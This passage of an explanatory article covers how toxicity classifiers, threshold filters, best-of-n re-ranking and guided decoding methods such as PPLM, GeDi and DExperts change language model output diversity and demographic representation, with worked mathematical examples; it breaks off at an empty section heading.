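# Toxicity filters, classifier-based re-ranking and output diversity in language model decoding

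## How generated text is sampled, filtered and scored

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Decoding turns those probabilities into text, usually by random sampling. Because the models learn from huge collections of web pages, some of their output is toxic, meaning rude, hateful or threatening. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to stop such text during decoding with a toxicity classifier, a second model that scores how likely people are to judge a text toxic. They can use the scores to block bad candidates, pick the best of several, or steer the choice of each word. All of these methods lower the rate of toxic text, but they can also change how varied the remaining text is, how often it mentions different groups of people, and how it portrays them.

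Toxic output first became a pressing problem with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI presented in February 2019 and that continued whatever text it received. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), Wallace and colleagues were the first to show, in 2019, that artificial prompts could make GPT-2 produce racist text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) showed that sentence openings taken from the web, including inoffensive ones, could do the same. Much of the cause lay in the training data. A toxicity classifier flagged 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus, against 0.6 per cent in C4, the web corpus on which Welbl and colleagues trained their own model. Their model produced toxic text less often than GPT-2 did.

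Toxicity rates from the GPT-2 era are a poor guide to those of current assistants, because developers now put models through post-training, partly to make them avoid abusive text. Post-training is further training on example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. An early case was Sparrow, the DeepMind dialogue model of *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), whose training included explicit rules, one of them against stereotypes. The text that reaches a current assistant's filter is therefore already fairly mild. It is also less varied. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a loss of output diversity as a frequent result of training on human ratings. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the base models, before any post-training, gave more diverse output on average across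 15 tasks than the finished models, though the finished models wrote better answers.

### From probabilities to text

Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "The woman worked as a" in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*. To use invented numbers, a model might give "nurse" a probability of 30 per cent, "teacher" 20, "waitress" 15, "doctor" 10 and "prostitute" 5, with 2,000 other words sharing the last 20 per cent equally. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system draws one word, say "nurse", adds it to the prompt, computes new probabilities for the next word, and draws again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of the words drawn at each step.

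Sampling directly from these probabilities works badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that it made GPT-2's text drift into gibberish. They blamed the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of words that are each very unlikely but together have a substantial probability. In the example, each of the 2,000 rare words has a one in 10,000 chance, so on average one draw in five lands on a rare word. If every step had the same probabilities, about 99 out of 100 continuations of 20 words would contain at least one.

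Searching for the most probable text fails in a different way. Beam search, which keeps a short list of the most probable partial texts and extends them, led GPT-2 to repeat the name of one Mexican university over and over. This happens partly because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model will repeat it again. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate sentences across the whole range of probabilities. Quality rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern they called the likelihood trap.

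Three settings let a developer work between these two failures.

To apply a temperature *t*, the system raises every probability in the distribution to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results to sum to one. This changes nothing when *t* = 1. When *t* = 0.5, the system squares each probability before rescaling, so if "nurse" was six times as likely as "prostitute", it becomes 36 times as likely.

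Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely words and rescales their probabilities. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with *k* = 10 to keep out rare words that make a story incoherent. The number of reasonable next words depends on the context, so no fixed *k* suits every case. A small *k* excludes most of the dozens of words that could reasonably follow "The woman worked as a", while a large *k* allows nonsense after "the United States of", where hardly more than one word is reasonable.

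Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, chooses each word from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The set is small in contexts where a few words hold most of the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more words. Toxicity experiments have often used *p* = 0.9.

| Next word | Model's own probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, *k* = 3 | Top-p, *p* = 0.7 |
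|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 30% | 55% | 46% | 40% |
| teacher | 20% | 24% | 31% | 27% |
| waitress | 15% | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| doctor | 10% | 6% | 0 | 13% |
| prostitute | 5% | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 others together | 20% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three settings ranges from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, to pure sampling. Every step toward greedy decoding makes the wording safer but less varied. In the table, the settings that remove "prostitute" also remove 2,000 other occupations and phrases, before any toxicity classifier is applied.

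Users of the large hosted models often can no longer change these settings. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, the service returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k value. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user posted a similar error message from a small GPT-5 model, which accepted only a temperature of 1. People who run open models on their own machines can still change all of these settings.

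### Where a classifier can intervene

The continuations that Dhamala and colleagues print for the example prompt include "social worker for several years" and "prostitute for a year before she was arrested", which were generated with different values of *p*. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives the second a much higher score.

A threshold filter rejects any candidate text whose score crosses a set limit, and the system then draws again. The filter also needs a rule for when every draw fails. Welbl and colleagues drew up to four continuations and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. They trained a separate classifier for filtering so that the same classifier would not both filter the output and grade it. Guard models in deployed systems, which are classifiers that check prompts or responses against a safety policy, often use a score threshold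 too.

Re-ranking, also called best-of-*n*, draws *n* candidates, scores them all and returns the best one, without applying a cutoff. It would return "social worker for several years" here even if both texts were acceptable. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models* (2020), a second GPT-2 model scored several possible continuations of a story and the system kept the highest-scoring one. The scorer can measure something other than toxicity. It is often a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and gives each response a single score.

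Guided decoding uses a classifier or second model to change the next-token probabilities while the text is being generated. For example, the probability of "prostitute" might fall from 5 per cent to a fraction of that while the probability of "teacher" rises. The best-known early method, PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), attaches a small toxicity classifier to the language model's internal activations and, at each step, shifts those activations in the direction that lowers the predicted toxicity. It also keeps the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) small, so that the text stays close to what the model would otherwise have written. The method was slow. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. They also tried a much cruder word filter with no classifier, which set the probability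 of every word on a list of swearwords and slurs to zero.

### Measuring toxicity

Nearly all of the research on GPT-2-era models measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 for website comment sections. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Perspective gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

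As Welbl and colleagues explain, a toxicity score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic, not that the text is nastier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, doubt that the scores show even this certainty, because Jigsaw normalised them on a data set that was half toxic and half harmless, a mixture unlike any real body of text. What the scores are supposed to mean is a separate question from how accurate they are and how high the false positive rate is (the share of harmless texts that a classifier wrongly flags).

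The standard test built on these scores is RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues collected English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, scored them with Perspective, and took 25,000 from each of four equal score ranges, so toxic sentences are far more common in the set than in an ordinary sample of the web. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are themselves toxic. The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores every one.

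*Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. If a prompt's worst continuation scores 0.62, the prompt contributes 0.62 to the average and counts toward the toxicity probability. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. The much larger GPT-3 did no better, with 0.52 and 0.50. On toxic prompts, both models had a toxicity probability of nearly 0.9.

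GPT-2 could have a toxicity probability of 0.48 if every continuation of every prompt had the same independent 2.6 per cent chance of being toxic, so the score does not mean that about half of its output was toxic. Both metrics also rise with the number of continuations, as *Aya Model* (2024), the report on a multilingual language model, points out. Under the same assumption, the toxicity probability would be only 0.23 with 10 continuations per prompt. In the original comparison of methods, the word filter lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43, while PPLM lowered it to 0.17. However, Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM because it was so slow, and part of its apparent gain may come from the smaller sample.

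Short continuations are also hard to score. Twenty tokens often give too little context to judge toxicity, and cutting text at a fixed length can split a word. For example, "The woman worked as an assistant" can be cut to end in "ass", which the classifier flags as toxic. Welbl and colleagues repeated their automatic tests with longer texts and whole sentences and found the same overall pattern.

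Results from different years are hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged RealToxicityPrompts prompts in 2023, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49 per cent. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active only until 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to use it to rerun the older experiments.

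### Measuring output diversity

The simplest measure of output diversity is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. Repeated phrases lower the score. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) credits the measure to Li and colleagues. The sentences "The woman worked as a nurse" and "The woman worked as a teacher" together contain ten pairs of neighbouring words, of which six are different, so their distinct-2 is 0.6.

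Distinct-n ignores how evenly the phrases occur. Suppose a set of texts holds 100 n-grams but only four different ones. Distinct-n is 0.04 whether each of the four occurs 25 times or one of them occurs 97 times. N-gram entropy separates these cases. Dhamala and colleagues compute it as

H = −Σ r(g) log r(g),

where *r(g)* is the share of all n-grams that the n-gram *g* makes up, and the sum runs over all different n-grams; they use runs of three words. With logarithms to base 2, the even case has an entropy of 2 bits and the lopsided one of about 0.24. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole texts instead of short phrases and define a decoder's diversity as the entropy of the distribution from which it draws.

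Any such number depends on which texts go into the pool. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) computes distinct n-grams within a single response, which mainly detects repetition, and uses other measures to compare several responses. One is 100 minus Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of one response overlaps with the others. Another compares numerical representations of meaning, so two paraphrases count as similar even when they share few words.

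A model's variety for one prompt can also differ from its variety across prompts. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, worked on chatbots with low variety across prompts, which tended to give safe replies such as "I don't know" whatever the user had written. By contrast, a model that always completes "The woman worked as a" with "nurse" and "The man worked as a" with "mechanic" varies its answers across prompts but gives only one, stereotyped answer to each.

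### Measuring demographic bias

Demographic bias is a systematic difference in how a model portrays, mentions or serves different groups of people. To measure portrayal, researchers give a model prompts that differ only in the group they name, collect many continuations of each, and compare the share of negative texts per group. They can classify texts as negative by toxicity, using a Perspective score, or by sentiment or regard. Sentiment is the emotional tone of the language. Dhamala and colleagues measured it with VADER, a word list with rules for context that gives scores from −1 to 1, and counted a text as negative at −0.25 or below. Regard is how favourably a text presents the group it mentions, and they measured it with a classifier trained on human labels. A text can have positive sentiment but negative regard, as in "The woman worked as a thief and loved every day of it."

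The choice of groups to compare needs care because writers tend to name a minority attribute and leave the majority one unstated, as Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*. "The gay man" is a common phrase, but a straight man is usually just "the man", so replacing "gay" with "straight" also makes the phrase unusual.

Differences in how often groups appear have to be counted across many outputs, because scoring the tone of each text misses them. If a model answers 1,000 questions about notable scientists and mentions a woman in only 50 of the answers, every answer may be polite and accurate, but the answers as a whole are biased. Rauh and colleagues call this a distributional harm, which exists only in the aggregate of many outputs, unlike an instance harm, such as a slur, which can be identified from a single output. Their example is the phrase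 "he was a doctor", which is a problem only if the model makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the prompt leaves gender open. A rule or filter that examines one text at a time can stop the sentence "women don't make good scientists", but it can miss a distributional harm. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* notes that Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes and still rarely mention women when a user asks about scientists.

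Rauh and colleagues divide benchmarks the same way. They class RealToxicityPrompts as a test of instance harm, and BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia about different groups, as a test of distributional harm. Only four of the 17 benchmarks they sorted concern instance harm. The aim for an instance harm can simply be a lower rate, while a distributional harm usually requires comparing groups.

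To compare how well a model serves different groups, researchers usually measure its loss on text written by members of each group. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. The 1.4-billion-parameter model of Welbl and colleagues had a loss of 2.40 per token on ordinary web text, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 11, as if the model were choosing evenly among 11 tokens at each step. Researchers compute the loss separately for text in African American English (AAE) and in White-aligned English (WAE), a comparison dialect that they identify by its statistical association with white speakers. If an intervention against toxicity raises the loss more on AAE than on WAE, the model has become worse at AAE in particular, even if it never writes anything offensive about AAE speakers.

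## What filtering and re-ranking do to the range of outputs, in theory

For any prompt, a language model and its decoding settings give every possible text x a probability p(x). Filtering, re-ranking and guided decoding each replace p with another distribution, q. The formulas for q show how much each method changes the output distribution even with a perfect classifier, and how a classifier's mistakes about one group of people change that group's share of the output.

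### Threshold filters

Let c(x) be the probability that a filter accepts the text x. For a threshold filter, or hard filter, c(x) is always either 1 or 0. On a single draw, the system produces x and accepts it with probability p(x)c(x). It accepts some text or other with probability Z = Σ p(x)c(x), where the sum runs over all possible texts. Because the system keeps drawing until it accepts something, the user receives x with probability

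q(x) = p(x)c(x)/Z.

A hard filter divides the probability of every accepted text by the same number, Z, so the relative odds of those texts don't change. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to write that they were first cultivated in Africa. If a filter accepts both sentences, the first remains 100 times as likely as the second.

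The KL divergence of q from p is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)].

For a hard filter, q(x)/p(x) equals 1/Z for every text that can still appear, so every logarithm in the sum is ln(1/Z) and the divergence is −ln Z nats. A filter that rejects 2 per cent of texts gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, one that rejects 50 per cent gives 0.69, and one that rejects 90 per cent gives 2.30. Kim and colleagues also prove that no other distribution that excludes the rejected texts is closer to p. For any such distribution r, KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) − ln Z, and KL(r‖q) is never negative.

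The divergence depends only on how much probability the filter removes, not on which texts it removes. It is 0.02 nats whether a filter deletes 2 per cent of the output because it contains slurs or deletes a harmless 2 per cent because it mentions gay people.

Filtering cannot produce a text that the model could not, since q(x) is zero wherever p(x) is zero, but it can make the output more varied. Suppose a model gives one toxic text a probability of 0.9 and ten harmless texts 0.01 each. The entropy, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is about 0.56 nats. A filter that removes the toxic text leaves the other ten with a probability of 0.1 each and raises the entropy to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. There are now ten possible outputs instead of eleven, but someone who runs the prompt several times will see much more variety. If instead the common text is harmless and the ten rare ones are toxic, the filter leaves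 a single output and an entropy of zero. The divergence from the original distribution is only 0.11 nats in this second case, compared with 2.30 in the first, so a small divergence does not guarantee that the output is still diverse.

The original entropy splits into three parts:

H(p) = h(Z) + Z·H(accepted) + (1 − Z)·H(rejected),

where h(Z) is the entropy of the accept-or-reject decision itself, and the other two terms are the entropies within the accepted and the rejected texts. It follows that a filter raises entropy only when the rejected texts are much more repetitive than the accepted ones. For a filter that rejects 2 per cent of the output, the difference has to exceed 4.9 nats. This could happen if a model keeps falling into one stock insult, but it is unlikely if the toxic texts are as varied as the rest.

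### Guided decoding

A filter needs 1/Z draws on average for each text it accepts, and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that this number grows exponentially with the KL divergence. If only one text in 1,000 is acceptable, the system has to generate about 1,000 texts for each one it accepts. Guided decoding is meant to produce a similar distribution while generating only one text.

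Bayes' rule gives the probabilities it would need. Let a stand for the property that the finished text is harmless. Then

P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(a | text so far + next token),

where ∝ means that the system rescales the results to sum to one. The language model supplies the first factor. The second is the chance that the text will turn out harmless if this token comes next. In the running example, the model gives "prostitute" a probability of 5 per cent after "The woman worked as a". Suppose that 20 per cent of the texts that continue with this word end up harmless, compared with 98 per cent for every other word. The rule lowers "prostitute" to about 1.1 per cent and raises "nurse" from 30 to 31 per cent. With exact values at every step, this procedure would produce the filtered distribution q without rejecting anything.

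Computing exact values is infeasible because the second factor is a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* that the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ continuations of 20 tokens.

The crudest shortcut is to ban a word only at the point where it would appear, as the swearword filter of Gehman and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues use the word "malaria" to explain why this differs from filtering finished texts. Filtering makes the opening "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, because many texts that begin this way go on to mention malaria. A ban leaves the opening as likely as before and forces the model to continue with another word. Suppose half of a model's texts begin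 with an opening that leads to the banned word nine times in ten, and the other half never lead to it. After filtering, about 9 per cent of the remaining texts have the first opening. After a ban, half still do, and all of these continue in ways that originally had a combined probability of only one in ten.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to estimate the second factor. The training data are finished texts with known labels, cut off at every possible point, and each fragment gets the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to predict the finished text's label from a fragment. At each step the system multiplies the classifier's estimate by the language model's probability, but only for the 200 most likely tokens, to save time. In one test, the system had to complete a rhyming couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymed with "fear". After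 seven syllables, it wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell on the tenth. The completions contained a slightly larger share of distinct words than the unguided model's, and Yang and Klein suggest that the difficult rules pushed the model into less probable regions of its distribution.

GeDi, the method of Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), gets its estimate from a second language model that can write in two modes, toxic and non-toxic, depending on a code placed at the start. Let c be the non-toxic mode and c̄ the toxic one. At each step, GeDi computes how probable the text so far, including a candidate token, would be in each mode, and applies Bayes' rule:

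P(c | text) = P(c)P(text | c) / [P(c)P(text | c) + P(c̄)P(text | c̄)].

If the two modes are equally likely beforehand and the text is four times as probable in the non-toxic mode, the probability that the text is non-toxic is 0.8. In practice, Krause and colleagues also adjust the two text probabilities for length. Two runs of the second model are enough to score every next token, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each of 20,000 or more tokens. The comparison also cancels out whatever the two modes share. If the second model learned about tone from film reviews, it gives words like "cinematic" a high probability in both its positive and its negative mode, so the comparison does not push other texts towards the language of film reviews.

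GeDi then multiplies the language model's probability for each token by P(c | text)^ω, with ω greater than 1, which is deliberately stronger than Bayes' rule. With the invented figures above and ω = 4, the probability of "prostitute" falls to about one in 11,000 instead of 1.1 per cent. GeDi also deletes the tokens with the lowest class probabilities, as long as enough total probability remains. It scores the text written so far without predicting how it will end, as FUDGE's classifier does.

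Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two small models without Bayes' rule. They train an expert on harmless comments and an anti-expert on toxic ones. Each model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token, and a function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new distribution is

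softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so each token's new probability is proportional to P × (P⁺/P⁻)^α. Liu and colleagues set α, the strength of the control, to 2. If the expert gives "prostitute" a probability of 1 per cent and the anti-expert gives it 4 per cent, the squared ratio is 1/16, and the original 5 per cent shrinks to 0.3 per cent before rescaling. A word with the same probability under both models keeps its weight.

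Liu and colleagues limit the range of outputs by applying top-k or top-p to the main model before the experts reweight the remaining tokens, so the experts can't bring back a word from the unreliable tail. They also tried using the main model in place of a trained expert. Each remaining token's probability is then proportional to P^(1+α)/(P⁻)^α, where P is the main model's probability and P⁻ is the anti-expert's. For α = 2, the numerator is P cubed, which on its own would be the same as lowering the temperature to 1/3. Dividing by the anti-expert's term offsets this only in part, which may help explain why this version produced less diverse text than the full method.

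PPLM does not multiply probabilities by a classifier's output at all. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, change the stored activations that the model computed from the earlier tokens and uses to predict the next one. If H is this stored history and ΔH is the change, which starts at zero, each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g/‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of ln P(a | H + ΔH).

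The gradient g points in the direction that most increases the classifier's confidence that the text has the desired property. The step size is α, and γ controls how strongly the update evens out large and small gradients. PPLM makes 3 to 10 such updates for every token, recomputes the next-token probabilities from the altered history, and draws a token. Unconstrained updates produce nonsense that the classifier scores highly, so PPLM uses the KL penalty and also blends the new and old probabilities in a weighted geometric mean, giving the new ones a weight of 0.8 to 0.95. It then applies top-k sampling with *k* = 10, so the updates can bring a token into the top ten that the original model ranked lower.

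All these methods only approximate the filtered distribution q. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some models and filters, no model that computes its next-token probabilities efficiently can reproduce q exactly, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. For example, a model might write a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter might accept only correct solutions. A model that matched q would write only solvable puzzles, and anyone could use its probabilities to find out quickly whether a given puzzle has a solution.

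Yidou-Weng and colleagues offer a better approximation. They use the main model to summarise the text so far and a much simpler one, a hidden Markov model, to sum over all possible continuations. The sum is exact for the simpler model but not for the main one. In their detoxification test, average toxicity fell from 0.254 to 0.015, and generation took only 14 per cent longer.

### Best-of-*n*

Re-ranking has a fixed cost of *n* draws and uses only the order of the scores. Suppose first that no two texts have the same score. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of *n* draws scores no higher than x only if all *n* do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. The system therefore returns x with probability

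q(x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

If each text is individually very improbable, it helps to describe a text by its rank u, the share of the model's output that scores lower. Ordinary sampling spreads its draws evenly over all ranks between 0 and 1. Best-of-*n* multiplies the probability at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. With *n* = 4, texts near the top become four times as likely, texts in the middle half as likely, and those at rank 0.1 only 0.004 times as likely. The average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under the new distribution is the KL divergence, and since the average of ln u is −1/n, it comes to

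ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| *n* | Largest possible KL divergence (nats) | Share that a hard filter would reject for the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 47% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 70% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 84% |

This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers treated it as exact for years until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gave a counterexample. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-*n* can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is, but the expression gives 1.84 at *n* = 16. The expression is accurate when the same text is unlikely to come up twice among the candidates, which is usually true of long answers but may not be when a prompt has only a few plausible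 short answers. If no text has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

If a model hardly ever writes anything toxic, a threshold filter accepts almost everything and Z stays near 1. Best-of-4 still moves the distribution by up to 0.64 nats, as the table shows, because it always discards three of its four candidates, even if all four are harmless.

Like a filter, best-of-*n* cannot add possible outputs but can raise entropy. In the example with one toxic text and ten harmless ones, best-of-4 returns the toxic text only if all four samples are that text, which happens 66 per cent of the time. If the ten harmless texts have the same score and the system breaks ties at random, entropy rises from 0.56 to 1.44 nats. Variety across a whole set of prompts need not fall either, and it held up in the best-of-2 tests in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

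### Unequal errors

The effects described so far would occur even with a perfect classifier. In an invented example with an imperfect one, a model writes 90 per cent of its candidates in dialect A and 10 per cent in dialect B. In each dialect, 2 per cent of the candidates are toxic, and the filter catches all of them. It also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the harmless texts in A and 20 per cent of those in B. Real false positive rates vary by classifier and data set.

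The filter accepts 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1 per cent of the candidates in A and 0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4 per cent of those in B. The share of dialect B in the filtered output is

(0.1 × 0.784) / (0.1 × 0.784 + 0.9 × 0.931) ≈ 8.6 per cent.

The toxic texts don't affect this result, since both dialects lose the same 2 per cent. The false positives alone multiply the odds of B relative to A by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. The loss from one filter is limited, but it compounds if a developer chains several filters that make their mistakes independently. Three such filters would cut B's share to 6.2 per cent.

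Suppose the developer replaces the filter with a re-ranker that scores every text in B slightly below every text in A. Best-of-4 now returns dialect B only if all four candidates are in B, which happens with probability 0.1⁴, or one time in 10,000. With best-of-8, it happens one time in 100 million. The size of the score difference doesn't matter. If a classifier gives A's texts a toxicity score of 0.010 and B's 0.011, the re-ranker selects B as rarely as it would if B's texts scored 0.9. A threshold filter set at 0.5, however, would accept every text scored 0.010 or 0.011.

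Real scores overlap, so this is an extreme case. If half of the texts in B escaped the penalty and were scored like those in A, B would keep a share of about 5.3 per cent. But *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found that the reward models it examined gave different average scores to most pairs of demographic groups. Ranking can also amplify a mild preference. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), which studied formatting rather than dialect, all four reward models favoured answers with bold text or lists, and the share of such answers in best-of-*n* output rose as *n* grew.

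A threshold can narrow the range of outputs at least as much as ranking does if it is strict enough to reject all of B while accepting most of A. Some systems combine the two methods. The filter used by Welbl and colleagues, for example, fell back on ranking when none of its four candidates passed. If such a filter rejected four candidates in five, it would use ranking for 41 per cent of its outputs.

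### Softer selection

Some of the loss of diversity comes from always choosing the candidate the classifier ranks highest. The simplest remedy is to use the classifier only to reject candidates, and to choose at random among those that pass. In the dialect example, this brings B's share back to 8.6 per cent, the same as with the threshold filter, regardless of how the classifier ranks the accepted texts.

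*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) offers a compromise that still makes some use of the scores. It draws *n* candidates and chooses candidate x with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)/λ), where r(x) is its score, with higher scores better, and λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-*n*. As λ grows very large, the choice becomes random and the original distribution returns. For a fixed λ and a growing number of candidates, the output approaches the tilted distribution

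q(x) = p(x)e^(r(x)/λ) / Σ p(y)e^(r(y)/λ).

This has the same form as the DExperts formula, which multiplies each token's probability by e raised to α times a score, except that soft best-of-*n* reweights whole texts rather than single tokens.

With soft selection, the size of a score difference matters again. Suppose harmless texts in A all score the same and those in B score 0.05 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. With four candidates and λ = 0.1, B's share falls from 10 to about 7.0 per cent. With λ = 0.01 it falls to about 0.1 per cent, close to the result of a strict ranking. At λ = 0.1, a toxic candidate that scores 0.9 below the harmless texts in A has about 1/8,100 of the weight of one of them. A developer can therefore pick a λ at which small differences have little effect but toxic text is almost never chosen when a harmless candidate is available. This only works if the classifier's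 bias is smaller than the difference it assigns to real toxicity. If it gives a harmless text in B the same score as a threat, no value of λ will favour the harmless text.

The guarantee on how closely soft best-of-*n* follows the tilted distribution is weak when selection is strict (small λ). For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With four candidates and λ = 1, this bound is 0.07 nats. At λ = 0.1, it takes more than 5,000 candidates to bring the bound below 1 nat.

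A different remedy could make the problem worse for a minority dialect. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied why the quality of best-of-*n* often falls again when *n* becomes large. With more candidates, the system finds more unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and dropped to 71.5 per cent with 512 candidates. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to recognise typical answers and subtracted a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar ones, which raised accuracy with 512 candidates to 81.1 per cent. They tested only reasoning tasks, where unfamiliar answers are often bad. In open-ended writing, a rare dialect may also look unfamiliar, and the penalty would lower its score even if the reward model had scored it fairly.

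### Why a small loss gap does not show fairness

Welbl and colleagues proved that comparing the rise in loss on each dialect can fail badly as a test for this kind of damage.

They consider a filter that always accepts the texts it approves of and accepts every other text with a small probability ε, so that it cannot reject candidates forever. Let n now be the length of a document in tokens, not the number of candidates. The filtered distribution is again q(x) = p(x)c(x)/Z. The acceptance probability c(x) is never below ε, and Z, as an average of acceptance probabilities, is never above 1. Therefore

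q(x) ≥ εp(x).

The loss per token is −(1/n) ln q(x). Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by −n gives

−(1/n) ln q(x) ≤ −(1/n) ln p(x) − (1/n) ln ε.

So the filter raises the loss per token by at most −(1/n) ln ε, whatever classifier it uses. For a 1,000-token document and ε = 10⁻⁸, the increase is at most 0.018, compared with an ordinary loss of about 2.4. The increase is small because the filter lowers the document's probability only once, and the per-token loss averages that reduction over all the tokens. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes rejected texts 10,000 times rarer but only doubles the bound.

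Welbl and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier that flags every text about female actors. Suppose such texts make up a tenth of a model's output, and the filter lets each one through with probability ε = 10⁻⁸. Only about one in 900 million of the filtered system's outputs would then be about a female actor, yet its loss on a 1,000-token article about an actress would rise by less than 0.02 per token.

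Best-of-*n* has no equally simple bound, because a text that ranks below all others appears only if the model draws it every time. Even so, the average loss may rise only slightly when a dialect almost disappears from the output. The re-ranker that places all of dialect B below all of dialect A cuts B's share from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent. If every text is 100 tokens long and individually improbable, the rank formula gives an average increase in loss of about 0.085 per token for texts in B and 0.008 for texts in A. The best-of-4 variant that Welbl and colleagues tested had estimated increases of a similar size, between 0.09 and 0.13, for all the groups they compared. Those figures alone do not show whether their re-ranker was fair.

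A small gap in loss between groups is therefore not evidence of fairness, even though a large gap is evidence of bias. Welbl and colleagues extend this warning to models trained on filtered data. If a new model learned perfectly from the output of a filtered one, it would have the same small loss gaps and be missing the same texts, but there would be no filter to inspect.

Counting the dialects in the output reveals the missing texts, but only if the sample is large enough. Chance alone could easily produce the drop from 10 to 8.6 per cent in the dialect example if we compared 1,000 outputs from before filtering with 1,000 from after, but it very rarely would with 10,000 of each.

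## Experiments on decoding and output diversity

Sampling settings alone can considerably change the text a model generates, and a filter or re-ranker removes more or less variety depending on that text.

### Sampling settings and negative text

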